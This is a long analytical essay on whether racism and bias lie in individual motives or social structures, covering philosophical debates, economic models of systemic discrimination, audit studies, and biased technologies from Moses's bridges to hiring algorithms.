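Matthew objects that outcome tests don't account for why a disparity arose. The economist Thomas Sowell points out that racial groups differ in age, and that older workers tend to have more skills and experience. Suppose an employer pays every 25-year-old $30,000 and every 50-year-old $50,000. If half of its group A workers are 50 and half are 25, group A earns $40,000 on average. If a quarter of its group B workers are 50 and the rest are 25, group B averages $35,000. Group B earns an eighth less, although the employer pays people of the same age the same amount. Matthew uses Sowell's point against the historian Ibram X. Kendi, who argues that anyone who believes racial groups are equal must attribute racial disparities to discrimination.

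Matthew also asks what makes an institution racist if it only passes on an older injustice. He imagines a pupil, Sally, who went to bad primary schools because of injustice, earned a place at a demanding secondary school, and falls behind there. Her teachers' impartial marking carries the earlier injustice forward, but it is far from clear that the marking is unjust. His other main example is American laws that forbid employers to ask job applicants about criminal records. Legislators passed them partly to help Black applicants, but employers seem to have used race as a guide instead, and the racial gap in employment grew. If outcomes define institutional racism, these laws are an example of it, despite their purpose.

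These cases weaken the structural account less than Matthew supposes. The marking may be fair even if the school is at fault for admitting Sally without helping her to catch up. The employers who guess from race are discriminating directly, so not everyone in that case behaved well. A structuralist can say that the law, the criminal records and the employers' guesses together disadvantage Black applicants, without condemning the legislators. Matthew does show, however, that an unequal percentage alone doesn't prove bias.

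The economist Glenn Loury, whom Matthew quotes, makes better use of outcomes by arguing that past racial injustice creates "a general presumption against indifference to present racial inequality". Loury admits that nobody can trace in detail how past events shaped present arrangements, but a presumption doesn't require that. It gives the people who set the rules a reason to look into the disparity and to consider how different rules would affect the disadvantaged group. In the pay example, an investigator would compare workers of the same age and find no gap, though she should also ask why group B has so few older workers. At the firm that hires by referral, she would find that the disparity came from how the firm recruits. Matthew accepts Loury's presumption, so he too thinks an unequal outcome can be a reason to investigate, though it proves nothing by itself.

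### How much do structures explain?

Matthew's dispute with Haslanger is about causes. Haslanger holds that racism and sexism are primarily matters of unjust social structures. In one of her examples, a couple, Lisa and Larry, have comparable jobs and equal pay. They have a baby, and their employer offers paid leave only to Lisa. They can't afford for Larry to take unpaid leave, so Lisa stays at home, becomes the main carer and later chooses more flexible hours. Larry ends up with a higher salary and more power in the relationship, although neither of them has a sexist attitude.

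Matthew changes the example so that both parents can take paid leave and Larry believes in traditional gender roles. The problem then lies mainly with Larry. The original example therefore shows that structures can cause inequality, but not that they are the primary cause, because Haslanger built it to exclude the alternatives. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to the invented referral firm.

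His further argument, that an explanation should give priority to the most direct causes, is weaker. If a biased manager rejects a Black applicant because of his race, it makes sense to start with the manager, but the most direct causes don't fully explain a pattern of hiring. At the referral firm, the most direct cause of each hire is a friend's recommendation. That explains why a particular person was hired, but the 90 to 10 split among recruits also depends on who already works there.

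How much of the racial inequality in a real country comes from biased individuals is a factual question. Matthew suspects there are more biased people than opinion polls suggest. He cites a survey experiment by Maria Krysan, in which white respondents expressed less liberal views about race the more privately they could answer. If he is right, some of the inequality that structuralists attribute to neutral rules may come from prejudice that people hide.

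### When may we call an algorithm biased?

The same disagreements affect software. According to *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* (2023), computer scientists, lawyers and ethicists often mean different things by "bias". In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) attribute part of the disagreement to competing ideas of justice. They describe a bank whose algorithm is less likely to approve loans for members of an ethnic minority. The algorithm predicts repayment accurately, and the gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. But the minority does worse on those measures because of discrimination and other injustices in schools, housing and work. Some observers would judge the algorithm by its accuracy, while others would object that it widens an unjust gap in wealth.

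Muralidharan and colleagues argue that calling an algorithm biased usually amounts to demanding that somebody fix it or stop using it. People should put power behind such a demand, through laws, official guidelines or campaigns, only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it persists among people who are well informed, well motivated and reasoning without mistakes. The rule doesn't apply to a philosophy seminar, or to a chief executive who decides that her own company's product is too biased to release.

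Muralidharan and colleagues apply this to a program that screens for diabetic eye disease. Human graders catch 90% of the serious cases. The program catches 97% of them in ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else, so both groups do better but a gap opens between them. People who think inequality is bad in itself will object to that gap, but people who think justice requires only a decent minimum for everyone may not. Because of this disagreement, Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that regulators shouldn't call the program biased. If it caught only 89% of serious cases in group M, it would fall below the normal standard of care, and they argue that using it on everyone would then be objectionable under every reasonable theory of justice.

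A more realistic version adds some history. Discrimination has pushed many members of M into insecure, badly paid work, and they can't afford time off for screening. So although M makes up at least 20% of diabetics, it makes up only 7.3% of the patients whom human graders refer to specialists. For every 100 patients the graders refer, the program refers about 7.9 from M instead of 7.3, and about 103 others instead of 92.7. More people in M get help, but their share of referrals falls to 7.1%.

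The program therefore widens a disparity that has unjust causes. Muralidharan and colleagues still think people can reasonably disagree about whether the clinic does anything wrong by using it, since a diagnostic tool isn't meant to solve workplace discrimination. On their final definition, an algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

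This warning is useful for regulators who might write a contested theory of equality into a definition, but letting the least demanding theory prevail favours whoever already runs the system. Applying the accuracy condition also settles the loan case in the bank's favour if the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, even though the observers disagreed about whether accuracy was enough.

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, had already used a similar ideal to put the burden on the other side, arguing that people who make automated decisions owe a justification to those they decide about. A requirement of public justification can therefore protect the bank from its critics or the applicants from the bank, depending on who must give the justification. Benton, in *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, doubts that public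 reason is the right tool and proposes auditing the implicit moral assumptions of the societies that build and use algorithms. One such assumption might be that a credit history measures only the borrower.

### Disagreements about the word and about the wrong

Some of this dispute is about the word "racism". For example, a firm that used to refuse to hire Black workers might promote people by seniority. Matthew would say that the seniority rule may not be racist but that another system may be better. A structuralist might call the rule racist and want to replace it, but both could vote for the same reform.

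They still have reasons to care about the word. Garcia regards "racist" as a charge of viciousness, and Matthew fears that the term will become useless if it covers everything that goes wrong between races. Cabezas, in *Is Conceptual Inflation a Problem for a Theory of Institutional Racism?*, notes that critics often say the concept is inflated in this way by theories that judge institutions partly by their impact. Haslanger wants the word to refer to whatever explains why racial inequality persists, and she acknowledges that she and Shelby may disagree partly because they use it to answer different questions. A word for a vice needs a different definition from a word for a cause, and evidence about the world cannot settle which definition to use.

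The deeper disagreement is about what is wrong. Garcia says that disparate impact, the legal term for the unequal burden of a neutral practice, is morally irrelevant. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that where it would be wrong to disadvantage a group on purpose, it must also be wrong to do so inadvertently, and that only the blame may differ.

Suppose an employer innocently adopts a hiring test that excludes most applicants of one race and doesn't measure ability to do the job. Garcia would find no wrongful discrimination, at least until the employer learns of the effect, or could easily have learned of it, and doesn't care. Muralidharan and colleagues would find a wrong from the first day. They disagree about whether the excluded applicants have a complaint from the start or have merely been unlucky, and redefining "racism" won't settle that.

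The case for requiring a bad motive looks weakest here. The applicants lost jobs because of a test that served no purpose, so they have a reason to demand a better one whatever the employer's motive was. Garcia's argument about luck is a reason not to condemn the employer's character, but it doesn't justify keeping the test.

Matthew adds that removing a bad outcome doesn't remove every wrong. Suppose institutions compensated the victims of discrimination so well that no inequality remained. The people who discriminated would still have acted wrongly, just as a thief has acted wrongly even if the state repays his victim. Structuralists can agree, because they can think outcomes matter and still accept that motives sometimes do too.

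### Indifference and carelessness

Both camps can condemn people who could see the harm they do but don't care enough to look. For example, an employer might, like the managers at the referral firm, adopt a neutral rule without bias, but then react to the figures differently depending on which race has lost out. Matthew says this is arguably intrinsic racism. A structuralist would also object to the rule's effects, and could do so before the employer reacted.

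The agreement is weaker when someone is careless about everybody. Garcia requires the carelessness to be racial, but the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom he criticises, does not. Scanlon holds that once a practice of discrimination exists, it is wrong to deny its victims important goods without sufficient justification, even "simply out of laziness".

Two managers might buy recruitment software that wrongly rejects many Black applicants. The first never reads test reports, whichever group they concern. The second reads the report and buys the software anyway, though he would have sent it back if the errors had fallen on white applicants. Garcia can call only the second manager racist, but he could still blame the first for caring too little about people in general, which a lawyer might call negligence. On Scanlon's view, the first manager's laziness also wrongs the Black applicants in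 particular, because other employers already shut them out.

The two managers may look the same from outside, since both bought the software and neither mentioned race. Someone could start to tell them apart by showing the lazy manager the error rates and seeing what she does.

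## How can inequality persist when the present decision-maker treats everyone alike?

A manager who judges all applicants by the same standard can still hire one group less often than another. Their applications partly reflect the decisions of earlier employers and referees, some of whom may have discriminated. Economists have worked out how to measure how much of a hiring disparity comes from this earlier discrimination. In other models, lasting inequality arises from mild preferences, bargaining habits or an unequal start.

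### Splitting discrimination into two parts

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) describes society as a network of decision nodes. At each node someone, such as a teacher, judge or employer, sees a person's group and a record of other facts about them, and makes a decision. That decision can change what the next decision-maker sees, or what the person is able to do. The focal node is the decision that a researcher wants to explain.

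Direct discrimination occurs at a node if two people with the same record get different treatment because of their group. To go further, the researcher has to choose a starting point, which is the qualification q that people had when they entered the part of the system she is studying. Total discrimination is then the gap in average treatment at the focal node between members of groups w and b who started with the same q:

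T(q) = m(w, q) − m(b, q)

Now suppose the decision-maker applied to group b the rule she uses for group w, while the members of b kept the records they actually have. If m*(b, q) is their average treatment in that case, the total splits into two parts:

T(q) = [m(w, q) − m*(b, q)] + [m*(b, q) − m(b, q)]

The first bracket is systemic discrimination, because both groups face the same rule and any gap must come from their records. The second is direct discrimination, because the records are the same and only the rule differs. A researcher can also split the gap the other way round, by applying group b's rule to group w. This may change the sizes of the two parts, and Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging the results.

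If the present decision-maker treats everyone alike, the second bracket is zero, but the first may not be. In a simplified example with invented figures, each application in a first round of hiring succeeds 27% of the time for group A and 14.4% for equally able people in group B. Anyone who gets a job gains experience. A second employer ignores group and hires 30% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without.

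| First-round applications per person | Group A with experience | Group B with experience | Gap in second-round hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 14.4% | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 79.3% | 54.0% | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 0.4 points |

Experience adds ten percentage points to anyone's chance of being hired by the second employer, so the gap in that employer's hiring rates is always a tenth of the gap in experience. Both gaps grow at first, as group A finds work faster, and then shrink as nearly everyone in both groups finds work. The same neutral rule therefore carries forward more or less of the earlier discrimination, depending on how many opportunities people had to gain experience.

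Earlier discrimination can affect a record in two ways. It may leave a person just as able but looking worse on paper. For example, if police stop and charge Black people more often, Black defendants can have longer criminal records than white defendants who are equally likely to misbehave on bail. A judge who knows this could allow for it, but she would then no longer be treating identical records alike. Earlier discrimination may also have kept a person from learning the job, so the groups really do differ in skill by the time they apply. An employer can't remove that difference by reading applications more generously.

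The choice of starting point can even change which group seems disadvantaged. Bohren and colleagues imagine a clinic where a nurse writes up each patient's history and a physician decides whom to screen for bowel cancer. One economist gives the physician identical files for Black and white patients and finds that she recommends screening slightly more often for the Black patients. Another has patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that the physician recommends screening slightly more often for the white patients, because the nurse describes their histories in more serious language. A third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that white patients are recommended for screening much more often, because Black patients less often know what illnesses their parents and grandparents had. All three measurements are correct. The physician seems to make some allowance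 for the nurse's language, but not enough to offset it fully.

### Why an ordinary résumé audit misses the systemic part

In a résumé audit, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are identical except for a name that suggests race or sex. If callbacks differ, the name must be the reason. The method is good at finding direct discrimination, which is still common. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates across the United States. For management jobs, Black applicants of either sex, Hispanic men and white women received 28% to 43% fewer callbacks than white men with otherwise identical applications.

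But a researcher who gives both applicants the same work history removes any difference that earlier employers caused. In the example above, an audit of the second employer would find no gap. Studies of real records have the same problem when they adjust for things that discrimination may have affected. According to Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination*, three Federal Reserve economists found that, after adjusting for credit scores and debts, racial discrimination in mortgage lending had fallen steeply since 1990. Their finding bears on how lenders treat similar applicants, but it doesn't explain how the applicants' credit scores came to differ.

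Some hiring cannot be audited at all. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) gives the example of jobs filled through social networks, which have no advertisement to answer. The invented firm that hires by referral fills its jobs this way, so nobody could audit it with fictitious résumés.

Looking only at the final outcome can also miss gaps within the process. In *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, women made up 51.5% of registrants and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet men and women had clearly different chances of reaching the shortlist for full-time and for mid-salary jobs, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The disparities came from several steps together, including the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose, the platform's filters and employers' choices.

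### How a first job affects the second

To measure both parts, Bohren and colleagues devised the iterated audit, which tests each decision and then works out how the earlier one affects the later one. In their first experiment, on race and work experience, they sent fictitious applications for entry-level sales jobs to five national companies in the car trade, including AutoZone and AutoNation. Every applicant had finished high school and taken a car-repair workshop there. Some also listed one previous job at a similar business nearby.

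Among applicants with no experience, 25.6% of those with distinctively white names got a callback, against 13.2% of those with distinctively Black names. After adjusting for city, the gap was 13 percentage points. Among applicants with experience, the figures were 31% and 27%, a gap of 4 points. Experience therefore raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black names and 5 points for white ones, so the applicants who would have benefited most from a first job were the least likely to get a callback.

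Bohren and colleagues then estimated how many applicants of each race would have had experience by the second round. They surveyed 107 hiring managers in the trade, who said that callbacks led to a job offer 55% of the time for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. They also found a median of eight entry-level openings near the places where they had applied. With eight openings, total discrimination in the second round was nearly double the direct discrimination, so about half of it was systemic. As in the simplified example, the systemic part was smaller where there were very few openings or very many.

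The abstract of Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, attributes the result to the same two forces, greater discrimination against inexperienced workers and high returns to experience. The researchers measured the callback gaps directly but calculated the figure of one half. They did not follow real people from a first job to a second, and the result depends on the managers' estimates and on using the number of local openings to represent how many chances a newcomer has. They also chose the car trade because an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps there, so half is not an estimate for employers in general. The second-round employers were not neutral, and the systemic half is the part that would have remained if they had been.

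### Reference letters that lower women's pay

Researchers had already found that referees describe similarly qualified men and women differently in letters of recommendation, and that language models reproduce the difference. In their second experiment, Bohren and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical résumés under male and female names and had it write the letters. In one letter, it described Matthew as "independently" leading projects, while in another it described Emily as "reliably" developing software.

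Researchers recruited 296 hiring managers looking for science and engineering staff. Each manager saw four fictitious candidates, rated how likely they were to recommend each one for the next stage, and estimated the hourly wage each would get. The managers had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real applicants.

Managers rated men with letters written for men higher than women with letters written for women, by 0.29 standard deviations on the likelihood of hiring and 0.31 on pay, and the men's expected wage was 21% higher. A third group was women with letters written for men, with only the name and pronouns changed. The managers rated these women about the same as the men, so there was little sign of direct discrimination. Women with letters written for women scored lower than this third group, by 0.27 standard deviations on hiring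 and 0.43 on pay. The pay gap due to the letters is larger than the whole gap between men and women because the managers slightly favoured women, though not significantly, when the letters were the same.

On this evidence, a manager who ignores sex can still pay women less if she trusts their letters. But the letters are a weak point in the study. ChatGPT first wrote one example for each of four candidates. Bohren and colleagues checked that these had the expected gender slant, then asked for more letters in the same style. If the men's examples were better in some way unrelated to sex, that difference would look like an effect of gendered language. Scores for words about ability, leadership and independence explained almost none of the gap, so it isn't clear what the managers were reacting to.

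Studies of real recommendation letters make the mechanism more believable. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) covers letters for more than 2,200 graduates. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, and letters for Asian candidates were notably less positive overall. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) reports that women on the academic job market got fewer letters about ability and more about hard work. In the paper's experiments, such letters affected who was recruited, and the recruiters did not notice the slant.

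### Does it help to know about the earlier discrimination?

A well-meaning manager might correct for the slant if somebody told her about it. Bohren, Hull and Imas tested this in the 2022 version of their paper, which used different experiments from the 2023 revision. Hiring managers rated résumés on which Black applicants had less work experience than white applicants, in line with the discrimination that the sociologist Devah Pager had measured. The researchers told the managers about Pager's findings and how the difference in experience had arisen. The managers still rated the Black applicants with less experience about a fifth of a standard deviation below the white applicants with more, though they treated Black and white applicants with equal experience much the same.

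That result alone doesn't prove the managers made a mistake, since someone with less experience may be less ready for the job. A laboratory experiment removed this possibility by randomly assigning workers to two groups, then raising a measure of performance for one group and lowering it for the other. Participants called recommenders used this measure to predict how each worker had done, and evaluators made their own predictions from those assessments. Everyone knew about the distortion and could earn more by correcting for it. The recommenders corrected for some of it, while the evaluators made no statistically significant adjustment for group.

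Sometimes the decision-maker lacks the information needed to correct for earlier discrimination. In another experiment, from the 2024 draft, recruiters chose 64% of male workers and 36% of female workers, although the men and women had performed equally well on a test. Hiring managers then saw test scores only for the chosen workers, so they couldn't give a woman credit for a high score if the recruiters had passed her over. Among high scorers, the hiring rate was 24 percentage points higher for men than for women, and 9 of those points were systemic. Among low scorers, the systemic part was slightly negative but not statistically significant, perhaps because having no score was better than having a bad one.

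Discrimination can also affect people's choices before it happens, if they expect it. In an experiment from the earlier version, participants worked for two companies at once and chose how hard to work. One company paid members of one group less for the same effort, and they responded by working less. The other company paid both groups by the same formula, but it also paid that group less because its members had worked less.

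All of these results begin with somebody discriminating, because Bohren and colleagues count a disparity as systemic only if direct discrimination at another node produced it. If the referral firm's 90 to 10 split had come about by luck, its hiring would still carry the split forward, but this would not be systemic discrimination by their definition. We need other models to find out whether inequality can last when nobody discriminated at the start.

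### Segregation without hostility

The American economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known model of how mild individual preferences can produce segregation in "Dynamic Models of Segregation" (1971). He put two kinds of counter on a board with some empty squares. He left a counter in place if a modest share of its neighbours were of its own kind, and otherwise moved it. The counters ended up in clusters far more segregated than this rule required.

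Schelling also described how a mixed neighbourhood can tip. Suppose a street has 20 homes, ten with households from group A and ten from group B. One A household will leave if its group's share falls below 50%, the next if it falls below 45%, and so on down to the most tolerant, which will leave only if it falls below 5%. At first, everybody is content. Then the most tolerant household moves away for a job, and a B family buys the house. Group A is now at 45%, so the household that wanted 50% leaves. If another B family replaces it, the share falls to 40%, and the household that wanted 45% leaves too. If B families keep moving in, this continues until no A households are left, even though on average they would have been content with 27.5%.

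The model assumes that people notice which group their neighbors belong to and care a little about being outnumbered. But they don't have to dislike the other group, and no landlord or official has to keep anyone out, so people's motives are a poor guide to how segregated the street will become.

Schelling couldn't show that real cities became segregated this way. In American cities, laws, lenders, estate agents and violence kept Black families out of white districts, and differences in income sorted people further. Schelling set organised discrimination and economic causes aside so that he could study individual choices. His model is more useful as a warning that, after such barriers come down, mild preferences could be enough to keep a city about as segregated as before. Surveys and records of who moves where are needed to tell whether this happens in a particular city.

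### Unfair bargains that nobody can leave alone

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor uses game theory to study how little it takes for one group to end up with less. Her models use a simple bargaining game in which two people divide ten units of something and each asks for 4, 5 or 6. If their requests total ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. People learn over time by repeating or copying whatever has worked well.

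If nobody can tell groups apart, everyone commonly ends up asking for 5. Once people can see who belongs to group A or group B, they can learn to ask for different amounts depending on whom they meet. In one stable result, A members ask for 6 when they meet B members, who ask for 4. No one has to believe that A deserves more, and the groups can be identical in every other respect.

Nobody can change this convention alone. A member of B who insists on 5 gets nothing, because the two requests add up to 11. A fair-minded member of A who asks for only 5 gets one unit less, but her partner still asks for 4 and gets 4, so the unit she gave up goes to waste. Both partners would have to change their requests, and each would need to know that the other was going to.

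Size alone can decide which group loses. If A is 90% of the population and people meet at random, a member of B deals with A nine times as often as a member of A deals with B, so B learns much sooner what works against the other group. Early on, when members of A are still asking for 4, 5 and 6 about equally often, asking for 4 always succeeds. Asking for 5 succeeds two times in three and earns 3.3 on average, while asking for 6 earns 2 on average. So B settles on 4, and A later discovers that it can ask for 6. O'Connor doesn't treat this as a law, because with other payoffs or starting habits the minority's faster learning can work in its favour.

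By the economists' definition, a person who asks for 6 from B and 5 from A is discriminating directly. O'Connor's model produces this behaviour without prejudice or any difference in ability or power. It shows that a few ordinary conditions are enough for an unfair convention to arise, but not that any actual pay gap or division of housework arose that way. Real people can talk, organise, pass laws and refuse a bargain out of anger, and many real groups began with very unequal power. O'Connor's practical lesson is that people who remove one unfair convention should expect others to form, because the conditions for them are so easily met.

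### When does inequality shrink by itself?

People in Schelling's and O'Connor's models take group membership into account, but *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) models a bank that does not. Each applicant has a probability r of repaying on time, and the bank lends to everyone whose r is at or above a cut-off. When a borrower pays on time, r rises by k. When a borrower pays late, r falls by c times k, so c is the ratio of the penalty to the reward. If an applicant is rejected, r doesn't change.

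For a borrower who is not close to 0% or 100%, the average change in r is:

k × [(1 + c) × r − c]

This is positive only if r is above c/(1 + c). When the penalty equals the reward (c = 1), a loan helps people whose chance of repaying is over 50%. When the penalty is three times the reward (c = 3), the chance has to be over 75%.

The formula also shows why the gap widens. If k is 0.05 and c is 1, a loan raises one borrower's chance of repaying from 80% to 83% on average and another's from 60% to 61%, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 22. Zhang and Hosoi extend this to whole groups. They state that the gap in averages will stay the same or widen wherever the bank puts its cut-off, provided that the advantaged group has at least as large a share of its members above every level of r and nobody has yet reached 0% or 100%.

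That statement needs an exception for low cut-offs. Suppose c is 1, everyone in the advantaged group has a 40% chance of repaying, everyone in the other group has a 20% chance, and the cut-off is 30%. The bank lends only to the advantaged group, whose members lose from borrowing on average, so the gap narrows. This still fits Zhang and Hosoi's wider conclusion that a bank can close the gap through its cut-off only by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anybody else.

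Over a longer period, the result depends mostly on c. Zhang and Hosoi simulated 20 rounds using mortgage applications from Massachusetts in 2021. When the penalty for paying late was smaller than the reward for paying on time, Black and white applicants both moved towards certain repayment. The group that started ahead could not improve beyond that point, so the other group caught up and the gap closed without any intervention. When the penalty was larger than the reward, the gap didn't close by itself. In the long run, the model splits each group into people who are certain to repay and people who have fallen below the cut-off and stay there.

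Zhang and Hosoi then compared changing the cut-off with two reforms that reduce the penalty, either for everybody or by twice as much for the disadvantaged group alone. A policymaker who cares mostly about equal outcomes often does best, by her own standard, to change the cut-off, because making the advantaged group worse off counts as progress towards equality. One who cares mostly about raising repayment overall more often does better by helping only the disadvantaged group, which has the most room to improve. The best choice also depends on where the groups start. If both are doing fairly well and close together, a large reduction for everybody can be better.

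A government could reduce the penalty by letting borrowers pause payments in a crisis, or by limiting how far one late payment lowers a credit score. Zhang and Hosoi think the model may suit renting better than mortgages, because a single missed rent payment can lead to an eviction filing, and an eviction can damage a tenant's health and job prospects.

The Massachusetts figures come from a model rather than a history of real borrowers. The application data don't include late payments, so Zhang and Hosoi predicted each applicant's risk from a few features, using a separate set of loans from 2017. The model also assumes that rejected applicants never improve their chances by other means, such as a better job or help from relatives. If many do, fewer people will be stuck below the cut-off than the model predicts. If the advantaged group has more of that help, the gap could be wider than predicted.

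## How can a technology be biased if nobody meant it to be?

Old decisions can affect people through the records they leave, as in the hiring experiments, and through objects such as bridges and machines, which keep working after their designers have moved on or died. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner compared new technologies to laws, since both can settle for decades who gets to do what. One of his main examples involved an alleged plan to exclude people, but another involved no plan.

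### Low bridges and a tomato harvester

Robert Moses directed public works in and around New York for much of the twentieth century. According to Winner, he built about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island so that buses couldn't use his parkways, the landscaped roads that led to Jones Beach and other parks. Better-off white people could drive there, while poor and Black New Yorkers mostly relied on buses.

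Winner contrasted this with the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the tomatoes loose in a single pass, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. The researchers were solving a problem for an industry in which large farms already had the most money and influence, and Winner did not think anyone had plotted against the small growers. Similarly, he thought the buildings, buses and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life resulted mostly from neglect.

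The harvester is the better example for a structural account because it requires no claim about anyone's hidden motives. But the figures don't show how many growers the machine alone put out of business. A federal programme that brought Mexican labourers to American farms ended in 1964, and small growers might have struggled without those workers even if nobody had invented the harvester.

Other scholars later disputed the bridge story. Winner took it from *The Power Broker* (1974), Robert Caro's biography of Moses, and Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) traced Caro's version to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses, and a regional planner who noticed the low bridges while driving measured one at 11 feet at the kerb. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. He also pointed out that American parkways generally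 excluded buses and lorries anyway, and that people could reach the beaches by other routes. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper responded in the same journal with a bus timetable. According to a post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of computing historians, they had discussed publishing the timetable alone as a refutation.

The planning historian Thomas Campanella also doubted the story until he measured the bridges. Braverman (2017), in *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State*, quotes his figures. The 20 original bridges on the parkway to Jones Beach have an average eastbound clearance of 2.73 metres, compared with averages of 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on three other parkways of the period. Campanella concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

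We would expect lower bridges if Moses gave the order, but a taste for low stone arches or a wish to save money could also produce them. The ban on buses made low bridges unnecessary at the time, but someone who feared that politicians would one day lift it could have wanted them as insurance. The case that Moses was prejudiced doesn't depend on the bridges. Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* mentions minority neighbourhoods that he demolished and efforts to keep non-white people out of some parks and pools. But Campanella found that the plans for another of Moses's beaches, Jacob Riis Park, included places for buses to stop.

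The bridges block tall vehicles, whatever Moses intended. According to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*, a bus full of high-school students hit one decades after his death. It is much less clear that the bridges kept many people away from the beach. Joerges says, on impressionistic evidence, that few poor Black people go to Jones Beach even now that many more Black people drive. In *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), his reply to Woolgar and Cooper, he adds that Moses's intentions play no significant role in his argument. He was disputing the idea that a designer can control social life by building a purpose into an object. A low bridge keeps someone from a beach only if she has no car, no train and no other road, and Moses did not control all of these conditions.

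Winner stands by the general lesson in *A Baleia e o Reator (prefácio segunda edição)*, a later preface to his essays. He says Moses's bridges can inspire people to look for politics in other objects, whatever they think of the bridges themselves.

### Three ways for bias to enter a computer system

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates algorithmic bias as an academic field to the late 1990s. One of the field's founding papers, "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, calls a system biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. A random glitch that loses one applicant's form isn't systematic. A program that refuses credit to people who repeatedly fail to pay is systematic but not necessarily unfair. The definition doesn't mention intentions, and the paper classifies biases by their source.

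Pre-existing bias comes from society, or from the people who commission and build the system. They may introduce it deliberately, but Friedman and Nissenbaum stressed that it can also enter despite the best intentions. This can happen before anyone writes any code. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, point out that developers of medical AI need funding and digital records, so they tend to work on problems that already have both. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, gets 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. A team that chooses problems based on the available data will probably widen this gap, even if nobody on the team is prejudiced.

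Physical objects can acquire pre-existing bias in the same way. In *Just Design*, Parvin (2023) gives the example of American office furniture, in which secretaries' chairs are much smaller than executives' and have less back support. A furniture maker could produce such chairs simply by copying what offices already bought.

Technical bias comes from the limits of the equipment, or from turning human affairs into something a computer can process. Friedman and Nissenbaum discussed the systems that travel agents used to book flights. An agent could see only a few flights at once and usually booked from the first screen, so the choice of flights for that screen mattered a great deal. Motives also played some part in this example, because airlines owned the main systems and their rivals complained that the rankings favoured the owners.

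Emergent bias appears only after people start using a system, often because society has changed. The program that matches new American doctors with hospitals dated from a time when few women studied medicine, so few applicants were couples looking for jobs in the same place. As more women qualified, more couples applied, and the program served them worse than it served single applicants. The designers had put couples at a disadvantage without meaning to, because they had hardly had to think about them. Checking the program more carefully before its launch might not have revealed the problem.

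### Why a lack of malice can protect a biased system

Friedman and Nissenbaum showed that well-meaning people can build biased systems. In *Race After Technology* (2019), the American sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that a reputation for neutrality helps such systems survive. She uses the term "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South, for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities but are promoted and seen as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past.

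Her argument starts from the common belief that racism requires a racist. Engineers who know they mean no harm see little reason to check whom their product works for. Their customers trust it because a computer has no feelings about race. But the data and default settings come from an unequal society, so the product perpetuates that inequality, and the people it disadvantages can't identify anyone who was prejudiced against them.

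One of Benjamin's examples is Beauty.AI, a 2016 online contest in which programs judged photographs of about 6,000 people. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had dark skin. The organisers hadn't told the programs to prefer light skin. One organiser later blamed the training photographs, which included too few people from minorities.

Benjamin doesn't expect hiring more Black programmers alone to solve the problem, since they would work with the same data and under the same commercial pressures. She also thinks malice persists. The New Jim Code includes systems that deliberately reinforce racial hierarchies, systems that reproduce those hierarchies by ignoring them, and fairness projects that backfire.

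Experiments support the claim that a neutral image protects a biased system, though examples like the beauty contest can't show how often this happens. In "Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination" (2022), Yochanan Bigman and colleagues asked people about cases of sex discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be motivated by prejudice. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. People who judge bias by motive therefore seem to blame a company less when it has automated its decisions.

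### Oppressive things

Benjamin focuses mainly on how people build and regard technology. Some philosophers have also tried to say when an object itself is racist. Liao and Huebner's *Oppressive Things* begins with a hotel soap dispenser. A 2015 video shows it working for a light-skinned man but not for his dark-skinned friend. The dispenser emits infrared light and releases soap when a hand reflects enough of it back, and darker skin reflects less.

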